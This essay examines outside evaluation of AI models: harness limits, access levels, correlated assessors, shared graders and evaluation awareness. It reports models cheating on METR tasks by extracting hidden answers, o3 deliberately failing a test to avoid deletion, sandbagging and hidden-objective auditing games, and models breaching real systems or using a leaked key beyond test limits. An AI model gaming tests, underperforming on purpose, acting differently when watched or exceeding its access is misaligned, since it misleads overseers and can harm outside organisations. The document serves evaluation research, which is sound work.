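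With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, even with reasoning switched off. An assessor with only the Standard harness would therefore have measured far less than the model could do, even at maximum reasoning, which OpenAI uses to find an upper bound in its capability assessments. A bigger budget would not have solved the problem either, since the 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9 per cent run about $19,000.

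ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The other score is the one to use for finding out the most a model can do. The two are easy to confuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness.

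OpenAI had found the cause a few weeks earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

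Outsiders could use both settings through OpenAI's ordinary API without special permission. But OpenAI's staff knew that the company trains and deploys its models with these features, and went looking for the fault. They also had a motive, because low scores on a well-known benchmark are embarrassing. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good news for a developer, so its staff may be less eager to find out what went wrong. A set-up guide like the one METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol takes a developer little effort to provide and raises the limit on what every assessor can find.

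### Eleven hours or more than 270

Sometimes an assessor cannot interpret a result. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

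| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

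A second evaluator with the same tasks would have had the same difficulty. If it also followed METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure, the two would probably have agreed on about 11 hours, but only because they had made the same choice. An assessor also has to notice cheating to count it as failure, and one without the raw reasoning text might miss some of it and report a longer time horizon.

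METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own figures. METR was less able to judge whether further training was teaching models to evade monitoring rather than to behave better. It said a traditional pre-release test cannot answer this question, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

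### Planting a fault to see what access adds

Researchers can also plant faults in a model to test how much each kind of access helps an assessor find problems. Since Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective, they have run such tests on more models and compared several methods.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that UK AISI ran with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. The red team could restore their full performance with a password, which proved that they still had the abilities. The other three models were not sandbagging, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people, acting as outside evaluators, had to identify which models were underperforming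 and on which tests.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, but could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three sound models and said it was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was underperforming. The activations had pointed to deception in an underperforming model, but they had also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to use them.

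The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it judged two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. It recognised that the model it had recommended for release was underperforming and cleared one of the sound models, but lost confidence in its earlier correct judgement about the other underperforming model.

The training worked much better than these scores suggest. One correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance in both underperforming models. But the training also raised some scores of models that were not underperforming, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed the second underperforming model.

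To assess a capability claim, an assessor mainly needs to know what a model can do, and often doesn't need to know whether it was hiding the ability. Access to fine-tuning would greatly help an assessor find out what the model can do, at least against the kind of underperformance in this game. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons. They also had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

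Deeper access does not always help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make 10 guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. All three were black-box methods, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Tools that used the models' activations did worse overall. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one of the easier groups of models, made little difference on harder ones, and in one case cut overall success to 22.3 per cent. Even the best methods gained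 little on the hardest models.

The investigator often failed to use good evidence. It sometimes neglected a tool, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or did not turn what it saw into the right guess. A skilled human team might do better with the same activations. The investigator also had no access to fine-tuning, which had helped most in UK AISI's game. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an assessor with the weights has found more than an assessor with well-designed prompts.

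### Whether asking questions is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so assessors have to guess which ones matter. Some failures, such as hidden triggers planted in training, rarely appear in ordinary tests. Black-box assessors also cannot examine the model and its filters separately, so they may not know which of them stopped a harmful answer. And a developer that knows the tests can change how the model behaves on them without fixing the underlying fault. They recommend that assessors always disclose what access they had, and get more access when the stakes are higher.

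*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum but sees advantages in it. Black-box tests work on any type of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and provide direct evidence about the system under audit. The paper considers their results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee now looks too strong, since Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. The paper also raises the useful question of when an assessor needs deeper access.

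How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim being tested. An assessor may need only the product itself to show that its filters can fail. GAO got past four companies' safeguards this way. To set an upper limit on a model's abilities, an assessor needs to fine-tune the model, or at least test a version without safeguards, using a good harness. To check the claim that a model will not sabotage a company's research, an assessor needs the company's own records, because no amount of questioning the model can replace them.

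### Why developers set limits

Developers' main concern is security. An assessor who can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. A helpful-only model could help a malicious or careless tester carry out a cyberattack. Supervising assessors also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the results no longer describe the version that customers get.

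By default, OpenAI gives assessors models and information intended for the public, and offers deeper access when it thinks the evaluation requires it. It asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss experiments instead of repeating them because, it said, few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise for fine-tuning on that scale. If so, outsiders would have needed computing power and technical help from OpenAI, as well as permission, to find more.

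Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risks with methods from other industries. Assessors can work through an API that lets them fine-tune a model or read its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can read sensitive documents in a supervised room, using accounts that expire and record every action. Casper and colleagues call indirect access to a model's internals "de facto white-box" access, and list it as enough for almost every technique that full access allows, apart from copying the model.

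Apollo had only three days with Astra, and the release date, which the developer chooses, is a more likely reason than security. Security is a good reason to keep the weights on the company's servers, but a team that already has the model through an API creates little extra risk by using it for another two weeks.

A developer that cannot give every assessor deep access could give some assessors more access than others. One team might fine-tune the model while other teams used only prompts to test it on the same tasks. If the fine-tuning team scored much higher, everyone would learn roughly how much the prompt-only teams had missed.

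## How many independent opinions several correlated assessors amount to

When three outside teams all report that a model is below a danger threshold, most readers will trust the result more than they would if only one had. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the teams tend to make the same mistakes. In the invented hacking example, none of the teams could fine-tune the model, so the later reports added almost nothing to the first. Usually, assessors who share some tools or training make some of the same mistakes and some of their own. Researchers in decision analysis and software reliability have worked out how much evidence such partly independent opinions provide.

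### Averaging estimates

Suppose n assessors each estimate the same quantity, such as how much AI has sped up research at a company. Their errors average zero over many cases and have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared error. The errors of any two assessors have correlation r, which is 0 if one error doesn't help predict the other and 1 if the two are always equal.

For r between 0 and 1, each error has a part that all the assessors share, with variance rσ², and a part of the assessor's own, with variance (1 − r)σ². In an average of the n estimates, the assessors' own errors partly cancel, which divides that part of the variance by n. The shared part does not cancel. The variance of the average is therefore:

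rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m equally good assessors were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of assessors:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With any positive r, m never exceeds 1/r, however many assessors take part.

| Correlation r | 2 assessors | 5 assessors | 10 assessors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
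| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between assessors' errors is 0.5, five assessors are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and ten to 1.82, so hiring five more adds about a seventh of an independent opinion. If each assessor has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points, the average of five has a typical error of 7.7 points and the average of ten 7.4. If the assessors were independent, these errors would be 4.5 and 3.2 points.

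The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), who found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that these upper limits are "remarkably low". As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty as a group of equally correlated ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, described what one more correlated expert usually adds as surprisingly small.

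The simple formula assumes that all assessors are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. In real panels, two assessors may share a method that a third does not use, so some pairs can be more correlated than others. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that the equivalent number of independent assessors has an exact value in some cases and can only be bounded in others. The formula also leaves out any bias that pushes every estimate the same way, so it is unsuitable for capability scores that are too low because of a shared access limit.

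### Yes-or-no findings

When several assessors report no flaw, a reader wants to know how likely it is that they all missed one. Suppose each of three assessors misses a real flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of flaws are invisible to all three for a common cause, such as training records that none of them may read. Each assessor still misses 20 per cent of flaws overall, so its miss rate for the visible ones, q, must satisfy:

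0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2

This makes q one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

The three assessors all miss the same 10.1 per cent or so of flaws, nearly 13 times as many as they would all miss if they were independent. Almost all of these are flaws that assessors of this kind cannot see, so adding a hundred more such assessors would hardly help.

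To find out what the clean reports are worth, a reader also needs the chance of a flaw before the check. Suppose it is 30 per cent and that the assessors never raise a false alarm. If M is the probability that everyone consulted misses a real flaw, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of a flaw after clean reports = 0.3M / (0.3M + 0.7)

| Evidence | Chance that everyone consulted misses a real flaw | Chance of a flaw after clean reports |
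|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 20 per cent | 7.9 per cent |
| Three independent assessors | 0.8 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Three assessors with the common cause | 10.1 per cent | 4.2 per cent |

The two extra reports are still worth having in the common-cause case, because they cut the remaining risk by almost half. But a reader who assumed independence would estimate the risk at less than a tenth of its true level. The reader could not correct this mistake by checking the assessors' individual records, because each assessor misses 20 per cent of flaws in both cases.

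The effective-number formula underestimates how often these assessors all miss a flaw. The correlation between any two assessors' misses is about 0.44, so by the formula any number of them are worth at most 2.25 independent assessors. That many independent assessors would all miss a flaw only 2.7 per cent of the time, but these assessors all miss one at least 10 per cent of the time, however many there are. For yes-or-no findings, one also has to know how often all the assessors fail together, which the correlation between pairs does not determine. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, made a similar objection to models of software failure that relied on a single correlation coefficient.

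### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. They were interested in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the answer most versions give. The idea dates from 1978 and was long confined mostly to safety-critical systems, partly because of its cost, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Now that language models write code cheaply, people have begun experimenting with it again.

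The best-known test is by Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

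In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those tests eight programs failed. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, although independent failures at their individual rates would have coincided only about twice.

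About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification had caused these faults. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

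Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The programs they tested had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees.

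The experiment also showed that combining programs can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that when Knight and Leveson examined every group of three programs with majority voting, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer that hires three assessors would likewise have good reason to expect an improvement over one, but could not tell from the number of assessors alone how large it would be.

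### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

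P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is the extra chance of a joint failure. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rare. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

In an invented example, Littlewood and colleagues suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them. The other 1 per cent are of four kinds, on which between 10 and 70 per cent of possible programs fail. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58 per cent of the time, and two randomly chosen programs both fail 0.37 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.0034 per cent of the time, which is too low by a factor of about 110.

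Assuming that failures are independent can make a safety target look much easier to meet than it is. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers want a majority-voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but the designers need seventeen because some inputs are harder than others.

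The case of the invisible flaws fits the same model if one flaw in ten has a difficulty of 1 and the rest have a difficulty of one-ninth. Two evaluators who have no contact during a review may likewise miss the same sabotage because it is hard to find with their methods.

The way out is to use methods that make different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the equation becomes:

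P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would, so deliberately different methods can in principle do better than independent ones. The effective-number formula also gives a value larger than n when r is negative. For example, if r = −0.2, two assessors count as 2.5 independent assessors.

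Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on a negative covariance in a real project. The correlation was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. It was negative in data from an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. A more realistic hope is that using different methods will bring the covariance closer to zero, which would still be an improvement if the methods are equally good.

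Littlewood and Miller also considered systems that work as long as any one version works. A panel of assessors is similar if a single well-supported finding is enough to stop a release. For five assessors and three equally good methods, Littlewood and Miller's result favours splitting the assessors 2, 2 and 1 rather than 3, 1 and 1.

### Majority votes

A developer or regulator might take the majority view of its assessors. In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. This result, known as a jury theorem, can fail when the voters' errors depend on one another.

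Suppose that nine models in ten are straightforward, and each assessor judges these correctly 90 per cent of the time. The tenth is misleading, perhaps because it behaves well in every standard test, and each assessor judges it correctly only 30 per cent of the time. On average, an assessor is right about 84 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of seven assessors would be right about 98.5 per cent of the time. Because the assessors tend to misjudge the same models, the vote is right only about 91.0 per cent of the time. Adding more assessors would lower accuracy slightly, towards 90 per cent, because a very large panel would judge every straightforward model correctly and every misleading one wrongly.

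Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in redundant software. In one of their examples, a system that votes among several versions of a program is most reliable with seven versions, and adding more makes it less reliable. The cause is a small set of inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail.

A majority vote is especially unsuitable for rare, hidden faults, because two assessors who found nothing can outvote one who found something. But if every alarm is treated as decisive, and three assessors each independently flag 5 per cent of sound models by mistake, about 14 per cent of sound models will be rejected. It is better to examine the evidence behind a lone alarm, as Los Alamos and Livermore do when their simulations disagree.

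### How to find out whether assessors share errors

Accurate assessors agree because they are right, so close agreement does not prove that assessors share their errors. If five independent assessors are each right 95 per cent of the time, all five will be right in about 77 per cent of cases.

The spread of the assessors' estimates does not show how many independent opinions they amount to, because it depends on both their accuracy and the correlation between their errors. If each assessor has a typical error of σ and the correlation is r, the difference between two estimates has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r). Assessors with a typical error of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 therefore differ from one another as much, on average, as independent assessors with a typical error of 7.1 points. Someone who saw only the estimates could not tell the two groups apart, yet the average of five assessors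 has a typical error of 7.7 points in the correlated group and 3.2 points in the independent one.

Measuring r, the correlation between assessors' errors, requires cases where the true answer later became known. A developer could use a planted fault, or an ability that users brought out after a release. Estimating r precisely takes many such cases. If errors are roughly normally distributed and the measured correlation across 20 cases is 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. The upper limit on the effective number of assessors, 1/r, could then be anything from 1.3 to 14. With 100 cases the interval narrows to between 0.34 and 0.63, which puts the limit between 1.6 and 3.

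Faults found by chance are a biased sample. The sample leaves out faults that every assessor missed and nobody noticed later, so the measured correlation will probably be too low. Planted faults avoid this problem, but repeated practice on them may change what they measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make separate programs more reliable but also more alike, and training on the same planted faults could have the same effect on assessors.

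For very rare failures, even a large set of cases would not be enough to show independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Similarly, a developer cannot justify claiming a one-in-a-million risk of sabotage by multiplying two assessors' miss rates of one in a thousand, unless it has strong evidence that their misses are independent.

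### Which assessor to add next

In the common-cause example, the risk after three clean reports was 4.2 per cent. A fourth clean report from the same kind of assessor lowers it only to 4.1 per cent. The developer could instead hire an assessor who can read the training records and who misses 20 per cent of flaws, whether or not the others could have seen them. A clean report from this assessor would lower the risk to 0.9 per cent. Even an assessor who misses half of all flaws, including half of those invisible to the others, would lower it to 2.1 per cent. A panel that already has several similar assessors should therefore usually add a different kind next.

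To add an independent opinion, an assessor must differ from the others in ways that help it find flaws they miss. An assessor from another country with new software would add little if it faced the same restriction on training records.

An assessor can also be too weak for its difference from the others to matter. An assessor that clears half of the faulty models and half of the sound ones adds nothing, because its reports are no better than coin tosses. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software. Two programs written by the best method may fail together less often than a pair in which one program was written by a very different but much less reliable method. They add that two mediocre methods that differ enough from each other can sometimes beat the two best ones.

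For numerical estimates, a reader can calculate roughly when a second assessor's accuracy should outweigh its difference from the first. Suppose the first assessor has a typical error of 10 points. Adding an equally accurate assessor whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with the first's reduces the typical error to 9.5 points. Adding a less accurate one, with a typical error of 15 points but a correlation of only 0.2, reduces it to 9.0 points if the reader gives that assessor about a quarter of the weight. The less correlated assessor remains the better choice until its typical error reaches about 19 points. With equal weights, it would already be the worse choice at 15 points, so a reader needs some idea of how accurate each assessor is.

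*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* provides some evidence for putting quality first. It found that restricting the panel to the experts who did best individually improved the accuracy of averaged estimates of correlations the most. Adding experts also generally helped much more than having the same expert use more methods. Judging whether an AI model is safe is a different task, but the result is a reason not to choose assessors only because they are unlike the others. Quality should also come first when there are few assessors and they mostly make separate mistakes, because an assessor unlike the others would then have little shared error to correct.

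Sometimes a developer can reduce risk more by removing the cause of the assessors' shared misses than by adding another assessor. If the three original assessors could read the training records, and then found the flaws they previously could not see as reliably as other flaws, all three would miss a flaw only about 0.14 per cent of the time. Three clean reports would then leave a risk of about 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent after adding a good fourth assessor.

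## Shared tools, data and people among AI evaluators

Two evaluators with different owners can still run the same test software, use the same language model to mark answers, and learn their methods from the same people. Each shared element can make their errors more alike and so lower the effective number of assessors. Researchers have measured this overlap fairly well for language models but hardly at all for people.

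### Test software and automatic graders

Inspect is an open-source test framework that UK AISI released in 2024. It gives a model tasks and tools, records what the model does and scores the result. METR switched from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect for version 1.1 of its time-horizon test, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, automates more of the work than Inspect does, much like the auditor and scorer that Anthropic used on OpenAI's models. UK AISI has built some of its alignment tests on Petri.

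If Inspect had a scoring fault, everyone who relied on that feature could report the same wrong result. But many people look for faults in a popular open-source tool, while a fault in a private one may go unnoticed for years. METR tested its models again after the move and reported the change. Other evaluators could make the same comparison deliberately by running a sample of tasks in two frameworks. Petri needs more caution, because its models decide which situations to explore and what counts as misbehaviour. Two teams that use the same auditor model may overlook the same situation.

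Many evaluators also use a language model to grade another model's work. Choosing a grader from a different company may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

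Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern using a different measure of similarity. This is a problem for evaluators, who would naturally pick the most accurate models as graders.

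Newer models still often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the correct answer often lost the vote. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody can be sure in advance which model will be best.

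A grader gives too many marks to a model that shares its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model by comparing that model's answers with its own. The other model gets 70 right, all among the grader's 80. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 12 times. The grader then awards 82 marks, although only 70 answers are correct. Kim and colleagues found in real data that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong.

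These percentages don't carry over directly to safety tests, because judging whether a conversation is dangerous differs from answering a multiple-choice question. But the same mechanism could affect safety tests, for example if the grader and the tested model both fail to identify why a laboratory instruction is hazardous. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and tested model against answers known to be correct. People can do this by marking a sample themselves. If they recheck 200 of a grader's marks and find 20 wrong, the grader's error rate is probably between about 7 and 15 per cent.

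### Benchmarks and people

Sometimes every model misses a benchmark question because the official answer is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On 160 of the questions, all 37 were wrong. On one of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. This is very unlikely to be chance, because each question had nine wrong answers to choose from. The models may have learned the same misconception, or the official answer may be wrong. Gema and colleagues rechecked the original MMLU benchmark in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors.

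Kim and colleagues also used MMLU questions, so some of the shared mistakes they counted may have been correct answers marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, since they make few real mistakes, and it might explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Even so, evaluators who used the same faulty benchmark would all mark down the same correct answers.

Public benchmarks can also lead several evaluators to overrate the same model. If the questions were in its training data, the model may remember the answers, and every evaluator who uses the benchmark will get an inflated score. Automatic scoring can have the same effect when models cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and METR discounted those that relied on a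 shortcut.

Because the field is small, evaluators also have colleagues in common. For example, Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk of UK AISI led the institute's tests of whether models sabotage safety research. Both are also senior authors on a benchmark, built with the research programme LASR Labs, that measures how easily models recognise tests. The institute's work benefits from their expertise, but a review of its tests that used this benchmark would not be fully independent.

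Many evaluators have also worked at the same few developers, as METR's founder did. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Apollo Research, Redwood Research and FAR.AI. A funder with a strong view of which risks matter could lead several groups to look for the same faults and neglect others, even without interfering in any result. Shared training could have the same effect. No one seems to have measured how much shared funding or training makes evaluators' errors alike.

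### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators who share no tools, data or colleagues may still be testing the same model. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, they may all reach the same false conclusion.

Suppose that a model sabotages 1 in 100 real tasks but never a task that it recognises as a test, and that it recognises 95 per cent of tests. Three assessors each give it 200 tasks. The chance that none of them sees any sabotage is:

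(1 − 0.05 × 0.01)^600 ≈ 74 per cent

If the model could not recognise tests, the chance would be 0.99^600, or about 0.2 per cent. If it can, the assessors would need 20 times as many tasks to bring the chance down to the same level.

Measured rates of evaluation awareness have risen. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10 to 15 per cent of Anthropic's behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research received two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) later warned that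 evaluation awareness could undermine assessments required by the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53.

A high rate of test awareness doesn't show that awareness changed what the model did. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to its retraining or block its release. GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with none in matching samples without the threat. It still answered almost every question correctly. This is reassuring about its behaviour in the test, but GPT-5.5 may have understood that Apollo was looking for deliberate failure.

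*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Models can act on information they are given about a test. In one experiment described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, o3 read a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it. Because the note told o3 about the consequences, the experiment does not show how often models detect an unannounced test and change their behaviour.

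A low rate doesn't prove that a model is unaware of being tested either, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal computations of every model it examined distinguished tests from real use. For this reason, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, studied both whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and how inclined they are to do so.

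Researchers have to alter a model's recognition of a test to learn whether that recognition changes its behaviour. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. They adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside assessors with only an API cannot use this method, but they can try to write tests that are harder to recognise. Varied tests reduce the shared error only if the model fails to recognise some of them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure which tests models recognise most easily, and it works with any test compatible with Inspect.

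### One testing company and four developers

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests that were meant to take place in simulated networks. All the tests involved Irregular, an Israeli security company that was also one of GPT-5.5's outside evaluators. Most of this information comes from the developers' own statements, though Google's case also depends on Irregular's account.

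| Developer | What its models did | Who connects the case to Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems in four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic, which named Irregular for three incidents and later said the same partner had built all four tests |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target | OpenAI |
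| Meta | Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company | Meta's spokesperson |
| Google | Gemini got into systems at three companies in May 2026 | Irregular, whose spokesperson said it was the same problem that had affected other developers |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the test machines connected. OpenAI (2026) gives much the same account of its case. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed the breaches to the Guardian, whose article The Irish Times carried as *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The article also connects Irregular with the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI says that was a separate incident.

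UK AISI had a separate problem in late July, when it deliberately gave models from OpenAI and another developer internet access during testing. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that the other developer's agent had left in public, so tests of the two companies' models interfered with each other.

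Irregular and Anthropic differ on how many faults there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both accounts could be partly right if the missing network isolation affected several scenarios and the name clash affected only one. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's post. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually had to finish a round of tests in 48 to 72 hours.

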